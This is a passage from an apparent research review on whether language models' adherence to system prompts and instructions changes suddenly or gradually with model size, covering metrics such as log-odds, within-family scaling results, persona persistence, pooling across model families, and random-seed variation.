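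Accuracy often changed much less than loss. When Gemma 3 12B predicted how individuals would answer survey questions, its loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, but its accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%. For Qwen3 14B, on a task about guessing number patterns, loss almost doubled while accuracy went from 69.8% to 71.0%. Overconfidence probably explains this. If two models both get a question wrong, one that gave the right answer a 20% chance has a loss of 1.6 on that question, while one that gave it a 1% chance has a loss of 4.6.

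Concentration can also make a model look more steerable. If training doubled every difference between logits, the medium model's margins would change from −4 and −1 to −8 and −2. Its steering shift would double from 3 to 6, but under greedy decoding it would write the same text. Dividing the shift by the distance from the starting margin to zero corrects for this. With or without the doubling, the ratio is 0.25 for the small model in the example, 0.75 for the medium one and 1.25 for the large one. A model complies when the ratio exceeds 1. Real training doesn't scale all differences equally, so the correction is only partial.

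### What a logarithm does to a curve

Log-probability curves look smooth partly because of the logarithm, as with the graph of GPT-3's arithmetic scores. If compliance rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, 1% and 10% over four model sizes, it jumps at the last size on a linear scale, but the natural logarithms (−9.2, −6.9, −4.6 and −2.3) form a straight line.

At high compliance rates, log-probabilities change little even when failures become much rarer. For example, an increase in compliance from 50% to 99% makes failures 50 times rarer but raises the log-probability only from −0.69 to −0.01. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), would rise from 0 to 4.6 because they stretch both ends of the probability scale equally. When there are only two possible responses, the log-odds equal the compliance margin.

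The even steps of 1, 3 and 5 in the worked example therefore come partly from the scale. If software sampled from the two responses instead of always choosing the likelier one, the three models would answer in French about 5%, 27% and 73% of the time, which is a less even increase. Neither scale is more correct than the other. A logarithm can straighten a steep curve, but if the margin jumped between two models of almost identical size, the jump would appear on both scales.

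### Which measure answers which question?

For a developer who wants to know whether users will get French, the right measure is adherence, calculated from text generated with the product's decoding settings. A model with a large steering shift but a margin of −1 will still fail to respond in French under greedy decoding.

Testing the claim that small models lack steerability calls for measuring the steering shift. If the shift is reliably above zero in the smallest model, across varied instructions and several reference answers, then the ability is weak rather than absent. An irrelevant system prompt of similar length would be a useful control, since any added text can change the probabilities a little.

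To test whether the change is sudden, researchers need to measure the compliance margin at many model sizes within one family, with similar training. Plotting the margins with and without the prompt separately would show whether adherence rose because the models responded more strongly to the instruction or because their default behavior became weaker.

Forecasting the model size at which adherence will rise requires the margin on each question, because the average margin alone doesn't determine adherence. For multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer and colleagues similarly recommend predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question. They leave open whether such predictions would be accurate enough to be useful.

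## How does adherence change with size within and across model families?

When a developer trains models of several sizes in the same way, differences in adherence between them probably come from size. Comparisons across developers mix size with differences in data and training, so they can hide a jump that happens within every family. There are few good comparisons within families, and most show adherence rising quickly with size, though the size at which it rises varies with the kind of instruction.

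### Five models told to give wrong answers

Farajidizaji and Raina provide the most detailed results for a single family. They tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which share an architecture and a recipe for further training. They switched off "thinking" mode so that each model answered immediately. They varied size but didn't isolate the effect of the system role, and they scored results as pass or fail.

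The tests used nine datasets of 180 to 3,276 items each. Three were multiple-choice sets (the reading test RACE-Middle and the school science tests ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA), where the contrary instruction was to choose a wrong option. Three contained texts to classify as positive or negative, and the model had to report the opposite label. The last three (MAWPS, Calc-asdiv-a and MultiArith) contained arithmetic word problems, and the model had to give twice the correct answer. Each contrary instruction had three wordings. For the science questions, one was "Answer the multiple-choice question incorrectly", and another told the model to work out the right option and then choose a different one.

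The Instruction-Following Failure Rate (IFFR) is the share of a model's correct answers that it repeats when told to answer incorrectly. On RACE-Middle, the largest model answered about 1,364 of 1,436 questions correctly and repeated about 57 of those answers when told to choose a wrong option, for an IFFR of 4.2%.

The sentiment results show why IFFR leaves out questions that the model got wrong. The 27-billion-parameter model misclassified about 10% of a set of social-media posts. If it follows an instruction to give the opposite sentiment on one of these posts, it reverses its wrong answer, gives the true sentiment, and appears to have ignored the instruction. Under that instruction, it gave the true sentiment on 10% of all posts, but its IFFR was only 2.7%.

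The table shows the IFFR in percent, averaged over the three wordings.

| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 70.6 | 83.6 | 30.8 | 15.7 | 1.4 |
| Social-media posts | 95.7 | 89.8 | 29.5 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
| Film reviews | 93.6 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
| Financial news | 97.7 | 94.1 | 32.5 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
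| MAWPS | 60.8 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Calc-asdiv-a | 60.1 | 24.2 | 29.7 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| MultiArith | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

The largest model ignored the contrary instruction far less often than the smallest on every dataset. The steepest fall came between 2 and 4 billion parameters on the science and sentiment sets, between 4 and 9 billion on RACE-Middle, and between 0.8 and 2 billion on arithmetic. The arithmetic figures for small models are the least reliable, because an unrelated wrong number doesn't count as a failure. The 2-billion-parameter model also solved only about 11 of the 180 MultiArith problems under the normal instruction, so its IFFR there is based on very few answers.

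On the multiple-choice sets, the IFFR rose between the two smallest models. Guessing may explain part of the rise. The smallest model got 57% of the OpenBookQA questions right, which is the expected score for a model that can answer 43% of them and guesses among four options on the rest. If so, about a quarter of its right answers were lucky guesses, and a model might easily switch away from a guess. On the two science sets, the rise may also not be real, because the smallest model's results varied a lot between wordings.

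The small models sometimes changed their answers, even on RACE-Middle, where the 2-billion-parameter model changed 2% of them. These changes are not enough to show that the ability was weak rather than absent, because any change to a prompt can alter a few answers. The study has no control for this, such as the share of answers that change when the normal instruction is reworded.

### The same failure rates as log-odds

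Percentages near 0 or 100 can hide changes that log-odds reveal. Farajidizaji and Raina don't use log-odds, but converting their published rates for two of the datasets gives:

| Log-odds of failure | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle | 3.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | −1.1 | −3.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.4 | 2.5 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −5.2 |

In percentages, the IFFR on RACE-Middle appears to drop abruptly. It falls by 17 points between 2 and 4 billion parameters, 56 between 4 and 9 billion, and 21 between 9 and 27 billion. In log-odds, where 0 means that the model ignores the instruction half the time, the same three falls are 2.4, 2.5 and 2.0. The gaps between model sizes are unequal, so the fall per doubling of size is a fairer comparison, at 2.4, 2.2 and 1.3. Most of the apparent drop between 4 and 9 billion parameters therefore comes from the rate passing through the middle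 of the scale, where a given change in log-odds changes the percentage most.

ARC-Challenge does not become as smooth. Its log-odds fall by 3.0, 0.7 and then 2.4 per doubling. The last figure is uncertain because an IFFR of 0.5% represents only about six of the 1,136 questions that the largest model had answered correctly, so a few more failures would noticeably change the log-odds.

From 2 to 27 billion parameters, the log-odds fall by an average of about 1.9 per doubling on RACE-Middle and 2.0 on ARC-Challenge. At those rates, obedience would rise from 10% to 90% over a four- or fivefold increase in size, which is fast but not a sudden jump.

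A failure rate depends only on how many compliance margins are above or below zero, so its log-odds can differ from the average margin. For example, a model with a margin of +1 on nine questions and −20 on a tenth complies 90% of the time. Its log-odds of compliance are +2.2, but its average margin is −1.1. Converting the small models' failure rates to log-odds therefore can't show whether their probabilities shifted without changing their answers.

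On the multiple-choice and sentiment tests, Farajidizaji and Raina read the logits of the permitted answers directly but reported only which answer had the highest logit. Comparing the logits of the right and wrong options under both instructions would give a margin and a shift for every question. This could show whether the 2-billion-parameter model, which had a 98% failure rate on RACE-Middle, was moving towards wrong options or hardly responding to the change in instruction.

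### When the wording decides the result

On ARC-Challenge, the 4-billion-parameter model had an average IFFR of 36%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the three wordings. With only three values, the best and worst wordings must have differed by about 50 points. The model must have failed on at most about 20% of questions with the best wording and on more than half with the worst. Two researchers who each used a single wording could have disagreed about whether this model usually follows the instruction.

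Farajidizaji and Raina conclude that wording matters most at 4 and 9 billion parameters, where models are starting to obey. Part of this effect comes from measuring failure rates in percentage points. A change in wording that raises the log-odds of failure by 1 moves a rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 98% only to 99%. Between 2 and 4 billion parameters, the spread across wordings on ARC-Challenge grows sevenfold in percentage points but only about two and a half times in log-odds. The 4-billion-parameter model therefore still seems more sensitive to wording than the 2-billion-parameter model, but by less than the percentages suggest.

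The financial news set is the most extreme case. At 9 billion parameters, the average IFFR was 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points. The rates for the three wordings can have that average and spread only if one is between about 2% and 6% and the other two average about 84%. So the model almost always obeyed one wording and mostly ignored the other two.

This helps explain why failure rates on two sentiment sets rose between 4 and 9 billion parameters, from 33% to 57% on financial news and from 37% to 50% on film reviews. The larger model may have handled particular wordings worse, rather than contrary instructions in general. A change in how the researchers ran the models may also have contributed. For the sentiment and arithmetic tests, they ran the three smaller models themselves and the two larger ones through a commercial service whose numerical precision they didn't control. All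 the multiple-choice tests used the commercial service.

A difference in service can't explain the reversal on MultiArith, from 5% at 9 billion parameters to 18% at 27 billion, because both models ran on the same one. The reversal may partly reflect the larger model's better arithmetic, since calculation errors can hide failures to follow instructions. Under the normal instruction, the larger model solved 97% of the problems and the smaller one solved 78%.

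*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski et al., 2026) tested whether models could meet two or three requirements at once, such as answering in French and using 10 to 50 words. A response passed only if it met every requirement, and each instruction was sampled from ten paraphrases to make the results depend less on wording. Among Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, larger models were more accurate and less affected by the order of the requirements. This finding mainly concerns "steering tokens", which are trained inputs that replace written instructions. The written instructions came at the end of the user's prompt.

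### System prompts inside 17 models

Usama and Chang, who compared models' activations with and without system prompts, also report results by size. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the share of altered layers, averaged over prompts, rose with size and then levelled off:

| Parameters | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers altered | 3.6% | 13.9% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 19.4% | 20.1% |

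In two other families, the share held steady or rose with size. It hardly changed between Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters (46% and 45%). In three Llama models, it rose from 36% at 3 billion parameters to 59% at 8 billion and 64% at 70 billion, although the 8-billion model is Nemotron-Nano, a version that Nvidia trained further. OLMo 2, with 7 billion parameters, had the highest share at 68.8%, more than three times that of the largest Qwen model, which is ten times its size. Usama and Chang conclude that predicting the effect of a system prompt requires knowing a model's architecture and training as well as its size.

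The flattening in Qwen is partly a result of measuring altered layers as a percentage. Larger models have more layers, so 3.6% is one of 28 layers in the smallest model, while 20.1% is about 16 of 80 in the largest. Between 14 and 72 billion parameters, the percentage barely changed, but the number of altered layers rose from 9 to 16. It is unclear which figure matters more, because nobody knows how many layers must change for a model to follow an instruction.

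The results also depend on the cutoff in this measure, which counts a layer as altered if its similarity score is below 0.95. With a cutoff of 0.90, the smallest Qwen model has no altered layers. With a cutoff of 0.99, even the least affected model has 10% of its layers altered. The ranking of the models stays almost the same, so the cutoff doesn't explain why OLMo and Qwen differ. But it does determine whether the effect in the smallest model looks absent or weak, just as a pass mark does for adherence.

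Even small models with few altered layers gave different responses under different system prompts. Usama and Chang measured how much a model's responses to the same question differed between system prompts, on a scale where 0 means identical text. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters and one altered layer out of 24, scored 0.49, compared with 0.68 for OLMo 2. Across all 17 models, responses tended to vary more in models with more altered layers (a rank correlation of 0.76). These scores don't show whether the changes were the ones requested, since a model told to "use only bullet points" could score above 0 by writing a different paragraph.

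The researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify the type of system prompt, such as persona or safety, from the change in activations. In the 14 smaller models, it was right at least 85% of the time at every layer, compared with 21% by chance. Small models therefore carry information about the system prompt throughout their layers. But the classifier apparently saw the same 19 prompts in training and testing, so it may have learned to recognise their wording rather than their meaning.

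### Does the system role need a larger model?

Few tests of adherence to system messages compare several sizes from one release. Mu and colleagues' results for two Llama models are useful because they test the same constraints in system and user messages. Adherence was 11 percentage points lower with system messages than with user messages at 8 billion parameters, but only 4 points lower at 70 billion, which might suggest that size helps more with system messages.

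Converting these scores to log-odds weakens that suggestion. The system-message score rises by 1.29 and the user-message score by 1.20, and the gap between them shrinks only from 0.57 to 0.47. Most of the narrowing in percentage points comes from both scores approaching 100%. If the same holds for other models, user-message tests may show roughly how quickly adherence to system prompts improves with size, even though they overstate how high it is. But two models from different releases are not much evidence for this.

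Families can also differ even when the role and model size are about the same. In Dong and colleagues' system-prompt version of IFEval, Llama 3.1 8B scored 8 points higher than Qwen2.5 7B under ordinary decoding.

### Staying in character for a hundred rounds

Most studies test only the first response after a system prompt. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models stay in character over conversations of more than 100 rounds. It used system messages to assign eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Some conversations were interviews with the character, while others consisted of ordinary requests for things like travel plans or recipes.

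The researchers compared a smaller and a larger model in each of three families: Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron (8 and 49 billion). They also tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemma 3 has no separate system turn, so for those two models the persona must have gone into the user's turn. Another model scored most of the responses from 1 to 5 for staying in character during the conversation.

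All the models drifted back towards their default responses, and ordinary requests made them drift faster than interviews did. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished persona responses from default ones had fallen by 41%. Larger models lost less of their character. On questions about the character's life and expertise, the grader preferred the model's response to a reference answer less often as the conversation went on, but each step up in size reduced this loss by about 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 23). The grader agreed with a human on 72% of such comparisons.

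These results support the view that larger models follow personas more persistently, but they give little evidence of how suddenly this changes with size. The analysis sorts models into three size classes, with the smaller model of each family in the first, the larger one in the second and Gemini in the third. It then fits a straight line through them, which cannot show a jump. The size ranking of the two Qwen3 models also depends on the measure. The "larger" one has over seven times as many total parameters as the 4-billion-parameter model it is compared with, but its full name, Qwen3-30B-A3B, indicates that it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, and so less computation.

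The length of a conversation could also affect where a threshold appears. If a small model and a large one both adopt a persona in their first response, but only the large one still has it at round 20, a test at round 20 would find a large difference that a test of first responses would miss. Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn more generally that first-round results don't represent how a model behaves later.

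### How pooling families can hide a jump

Sun and Wang pooled 4,569 models from many families and found no sharp transition in IFEval scores. Their data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models run by Hugging Face. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the same public testing software produced all the results, which makes them easier to compare. The second version of the leaderboard stopped accepting models in March 2025, so it contains no models released since then.

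Sun and Wang published the analysis in *Neurocomputing* in 2025. It appears to develop an earlier preprint by Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024), *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that the analysis also covered 1,186 models on six easier benchmarks and found no sharp transition there either. Sun and Wang call the pattern "gradual emergent abilities". On the harder benchmarks, which include IFEval, scores improved with size up to about 84 billion parameters, but further gains were unpredictable beyond that.

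The analysis treated architecture as a random effect to allow for differences between architectures. In its usual form, this lets architectures differ in average score but assumes that the curve relating score to size has the same shape and the same position along the size axis for all of them, so it wouldn't account for families that improve at different sizes. The sample also mixed pretrained models with ones that had further training, and the two groups' scores differed significantly.

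*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) lists leaderboard scores alongside model sizes and release dates, which show how much variation pooling has to average over. These are some of its figures for IFEval, which puts the instructions in the user's message and scores them as pass or fail:

| Model | Parameters | Release | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | July 2024 | 79% |
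| Gemma 2 9B | 9B | June 2024 | 74% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27B | June 2024 | 80% |
| DeepSeek 67B | 67B | January 2024 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | July 2024 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72B | September 2024 | 86% |
| Qwen2 72B | 72B | June 2024 | 80% |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 110B | April 2024 | 59% |

Llama 3.1 8B outscored Qwen1.5 110B by 20 points with about one-fourteenth as many parameters. Within a single release, larger models did better, but only by 8 points for Llama 3.1 and 6 for Gemma 2. Qwen's large models gained 27 points in five months while getting smaller. A curve fitted to all these models would mostly reflect which developers released models of which size, and when.

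Pooling could hide even perfectly sharp jumps. Suppose that adherence in every family is 10% below some threshold size and 90% above it, but that the threshold differs between families. If F(N) is the share of families whose threshold is below size N, then the average adherence at that size is

average(N) = 10% + 80% × F(N)

With four families whose thresholds are at 2, 6, 15 and 40 billion parameters, models of different sizes would have these averages:

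| Parameters | 1B | 4B | 10B | 30B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families past their threshold | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Average adherence | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

Average adherence across families rises steadily with model size, although no single family improves gradually. The shape of the average curve reflects only how the families' thresholds, the sizes at which they suddenly improve, are spread out. A smooth pooled curve is therefore weak evidence against sudden changes within families.

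Pooling model families can also create a jump in adherence. If one developer releases only small models with about 20% adherence, and another releases only large models with about 80%, the combined graph will rise steeply between them, even if adherence doesn't improve with size within either family.

The same averaging happens within a family when researchers combine different instructions. Across all nine of Farajidizaji and Raina's datasets, the average IFFR falls from 79% to 68%, 36%, 23% and 5% as the models grow, so the largest single drop is 32 points. On six of the nine datasets, however, the IFFR falls by between 47 and 62 points in a single step between model sizes. Averaging over wordings probably hides similar differences, since in the financial news results one wording worked almost perfectly at 9 billion parameters while the others mostly failed.

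To avoid this, researchers can fit a separate curve to each family and instruction, then compare where the curves rise and how steeply. This requires several sizes per family, because with only two, as in the persona study, a gradual rise and a sudden step fit the data equally well.

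## Do any jumps survive continuous metrics?

Some jumps do survive, but most are bends in a curve or differences between training runs, not sudden changes at a particular model size. In Anthropic's pronoun test, for example, a threshold appeared in a score calculated from probabilities. The other main evidence comes from exam questions and synthetic tasks, and none of the studies cited here has repeated those designs for adherence to system prompts.

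### Bends, steep slopes and discontinuities

"Jump" can refer to three different shapes. At a discontinuity, two models on either side of a threshold size differ in score by a fixed amount, however close they are in size. On a steep slope, the difference in score between two models shrinks towards zero as their sizes get closer. At a bend, the score stays flat up to some size and then starts to climb, perhaps slowly.

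The table shows invented scores for each shape, with the change centred on or starting at 10 billion parameters.

| Parameters | 5B | 9B | 11B | 20B | 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Steep slope | 1 | 21 | 38 | 59 | 60 |
| Bend | 0 | 0 | 4 | 30 | 60 |

Testing only the smallest and largest models would not distinguish these curves. But between 9 and 11 billion parameters, the score rises by 60 points on the curve with the discontinuity, 17 on the one with the slope and 4 on the one with the bend.

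A bend supports two of the three claims in the usual definition of emergence. The small models lack the ability, and nobody could predict its arrival by extending a flat line. But the change isn't sharp. Physicists also distinguish these cases, as Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, explain. In a first-order phase transition, such as water turning to vapour, a quantity like density jumps. In a continuous one, the quantity rises smoothly from zero. (Their own evidence for a transition in language models comes from one network with 3.6 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare character by character.)

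### Plotting scores against loss

The best-known reply to the artifact view changes the horizontal axis of the graph. Size is an incomplete measure of how much a model has learned, because a small model trained on a lot of text can match a larger one trained on less. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss instead, which is the average loss per token on the pretraining text. (Wei and colleagues had included a similar graph in their 2022 survey.)

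Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, saving a copy about every 43 billion tokens. They also did 28 shorter training runs with models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters. All the models used the same text mixture, tokenizer and basic architecture. They tested the models, without instruction tuning, on twelve sets of questions.

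Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve sets, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then climbed. Those four were MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

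To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had caused the jumps, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability that models gave the correct option began to rise only once their loss fell below the same threshold. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they argue that this wasn't real progress. Their version of the score adds up the squared errors over all the options, and lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% scores 1.5 on average, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, even though neither has learned anything about the questions. The models they tested did no better than 0.75 until their loss fell below the threshold.

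Du and colleagues make the same objection to Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 analysis of Google's LaMDA models, in which jumps disappeared under the Brier score. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options. If so, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks, and only the largest LaMDA model did better. The smooth curve would then mostly reflect smaller models becoming less overconfident.

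A test of system prompts could go wrong in the same way. The compliance margin could rise smoothly with model size but rise just as much without the instruction, leaving the steering shift at zero.

### A threshold in loss is hard to find in parameters

Du and colleagues propose to define an ability as emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If guessing counts as 0, performance at loss L is

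performance(L) = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where η is the threshold and f is a function that increases as the loss falls. With a fixed amount of training text, they take the loss of a model with N parameters to be

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no amount of extra size can remove, and N₀ and α are positive constants. Setting L(N) equal to η gives the size at which the ability appears:

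N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Under this formula, a smooth fall in loss can produce a threshold in size, but that threshold is hard to forecast. Suppose that N₀ is 10 million, α is 0.1 and L∞ is 1.7 (all invented). The ability then appears at about 10 billion parameters if η is 2.2, and at about 95 billion if η is 2.1. An error of 0.1 in the loss threshold would therefore change the forecast size about ninefold.

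The definition says nothing about how fast performance rises below the threshold, and in the experiments it rose gradually. Du and colleagues therefore found a bend, not a discontinuity. Even the bend depends partly on how researchers draw the curve. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, describe performance with the formula

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

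which is flat at B until the loss L falls to E, and then rises in a straight line with slope A. They acknowledge that earlier researchers fitted scores well with an exponential curve, which has no bend at all. They chose the bent line because it gives the start of the rise a definite location.

Noise makes a true bend hard to distinguish from a curve that starts out almost flat. When accuracy is near 25%, the margin of error is about 0.7 points on the 14,042 MMLU questions Du used and about 2.3 points on the 1,346 C-Eval questions. Smaller improvements before the threshold could easily go unnoticed in the accuracy scores, although probabilities should be more sensitive.

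Snell and colleagues also saw bends under a probability-based metric, on MMLU and a set of commonsense questions, but they could predict some of them. They trained weak models further on different amounts of data from a task, which moved the bend towards weaker models. They then worked backwards to estimate where the bend would be without that extra training. On four benchmarks, their estimates were within 0.1 of the loss at which the bend actually occurred. In some cases, the method worked using only models trained with a quarter of the computation needed to reach the bend. So researchers can sometimes predict an ability while models are still scoring at the level of guessing, provided that they can do more than extrapolate from those scores.

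### Did the models lack knowledge or the answer format?

A model can have learned a fact and still fail a multiple-choice question about it. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model in training became able to use facts in different kinds of question. The model could use them to complete sentences after 70,000 training steps, answer open questions after 85,000, and answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000. Questions that asked for the wrong option took 868,000. A flat MMLU score may therefore partly reflect trouble with the format, just as a failure to answer in French may reflect poor French rather than trouble following instructions.

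The multiple-choice format can't explain everything Du and colleagues found. One of their reading tests used a format similar to MMLU's, and scores on it improved from the start. They attribute the difference to difficulty, since the reading test supplies an article that contains the answer while MMLU requires outside knowledge. The mathematics problems weren't multiple-choice, but Du and colleagues scored them only as right or wrong.

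Another possibility is that some models were trained more on the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, adjusted for this and found that most apparent emergence disappeared, including cases that the choice of metric couldn't explain. After the adjustment, MMLU accuracy still bent upward, but at a much smaller scale, which weakens the case that the original thresholds marked a minimum model size.

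The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci) describes an experiment in which Gu and colleagues (2025) found sharp transitions in loss itself. They mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, models memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Gu and colleagues found a similar transition with model size, and both appeared in validation loss (the loss on text held back from training). Neither all-or-nothing scoring nor multiple-choice format can explain these transitions. However, the experiment tested how models memorise facts, whereas following an instruction requires a model to use information already in its prompt.

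### Two hundred copies of one model

Scaling graphs usually show one model of each size. A model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples depend on a number called the random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues investigated whether this randomness could produce apparent jumps.

They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 copies of each model size with different random seeds. In a second task, models learned to count from one number to another, with 250 copies per size. At many sizes, some copies handled the longer problems well, others mostly failed, and few fell in between. On the addition task, both the share of successful copies and their average score rose gradually as the models grew.

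An average over all the copies can hide these clusters, just as an average over model families can hide jumps within each family. Suppose that failed copies always score 5% and successful ones 90%. For five model sizes with invented success shares, this gives:

| Model size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of copies that succeed | 10% | 30% | 45% | 70% | 90% |
| Average score | 14% | 31% | 43% | 65% | 82% |
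| Most common score | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, while the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. Suppose a researcher trains one model of each size. There is about a 57% chance that the five results form a single step from 5% to 90%, which could come between any two neighbouring sizes, and a 41% chance that the score drops at least once from one size to the next. Two researchers could follow the same procedure and report thresholds at different sizes, or one could report emergence and the other a jagged line. Adding test questions wouldn't prevent these disagreements, because the models really do differ.

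Using the same seed for every model size doesn't remove the problem. Zhao, Qin and colleagues point out that the starting parameters a seed produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another. On the counting task, they found one seed whose results jumped and another whose results rose almost in a straight line.

They respond to the artifact view by showing that the clusters remained under a continuous score. For each problem, they took the model's highest loss on any token of the correct answer, then averaged these losses over all the problems. This score changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, but the copies still formed two groups on the addition task. All-or-nothing scoring therefore didn't create the gap between success and failure.

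The experiment also showed something closer to a true threshold. Two clusters appeared suddenly when the addition models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer. On the counting task, models with one layer never handled longer sequences, however wide they were. The researchers interpret this as the minimum capacity needed for the task. Most copies succeeded only well above that minimum, so a graph with one model per size would probably put the threshold too high.

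### Qwen models that forgot how to answer

Training a large language model 200 times would cost too much, so for Qwen2.5, Zhao, Qin and colleagues retrained only from a partly randomized model. They replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds for the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

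When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored almost 0%. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one near 0% and one at 25% or above. At 20% or more, all the copies scored around the level of guessing or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached at least the level of guessing with the 10% mixture. The smaller model's split also appeared in its loss. In a statistical test, the probability of such a clear split was below 0.001 if the results really formed a single group.

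A model that guesses among four options should get 25%, so a score near 0% means that it isn't giving valid answers. The copies in the low cluster had failed to relearn the answer format. Answering in the required form is a basic kind of compliance, so this experiment is more relevant to adherence than most tests of knowledge. But the copies had to learn the format from training examples rather than from an instruction that someone could add or remove.

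The comparison between the two sizes is also imperfect because the researchers trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for only two. Some of the larger model's reliability may have come from the extra training.

### Do ordinary training runs split into clusters?

Results from full pretraining runs are less dramatic. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was similar across runs of the same size. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both at 410 million parameters, and both had loss spikes during training.

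Averages can hide differences between runs, though. The runs agreed only moderately on individual questions (about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also examined ten Pythia runs per size, but on the narrow task of continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. Only some runs ever learned it at smaller sizes, but all ten did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Success meant that the right number was the most likely next token, so the sharp division between runs came from a pass mark. Still, the two sets of results are consistent if chance affects which narrow skills a model acquires and benchmarks average over many such skills.

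For system prompts, this suggests the conjecture that a score covering hundreds of varied instructions might differ little between training runs, while adherence to a single instruction such as "answer only in French" might differ a lot. Developers usually release one model of each size, so outsiders can't tell whether Qwen3.5's sharp changes between neighbouring sizes would reappear if its developer retrained the models.

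### Repeating the experiments with system prompts

Pretrained models haven't learned to treat a system prompt as an instruction, so researchers using Du's design would first have to give every checkpoint the same instruction tuning. They could then plot the steering shift against pretraining loss. A shift no larger than an irrelevant prompt produces would be the equivalent of chance performance. If the shift stayed at that level until the loss fell to a threshold, small models would lack steerability even by a continuous measure. This method wouldn't work for comparing Llama with Qwen, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text.

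The experiment with random seeds would be easier to adapt. A team could give one pretrained model the same instruction tuning with 80 different seeds, repeat this at several model sizes, and measure the compliance margin for each copy. Two clusters of margins would mean some copies had learned to follow the system prompt and others hadn't.

A grammar experiment by Zhao, Qin and colleagues suggests one reason clusters might form. They trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules equally well, either moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one. On new sentences where the rules gave different answers, most six-layer models followed the main-verb rule almost perfectly, and some followed the other rule. Three-layer models applied neither consistently and scored around 70%. Instruction-tuning data could be ambiguous in the same way. If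 the user writes in French in every training conversation where the system prompt asks for French, a model could learn either to obey the system prompt or to copy the user's language. Telling these apart would require a test in which the system prompt asks for French and the user writes in English.

### Emergence without a steep curve

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that the shape of the curve is the wrong thing to study. In physics, a property is emergent when a system becomes organised in a way that allows a new, simpler description, whether or not the change is sudden. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts the flow of water from quantities such as pressure and total mass. This description "screens off" the molecules, meaning that their individual positions add nothing useful to the prediction.

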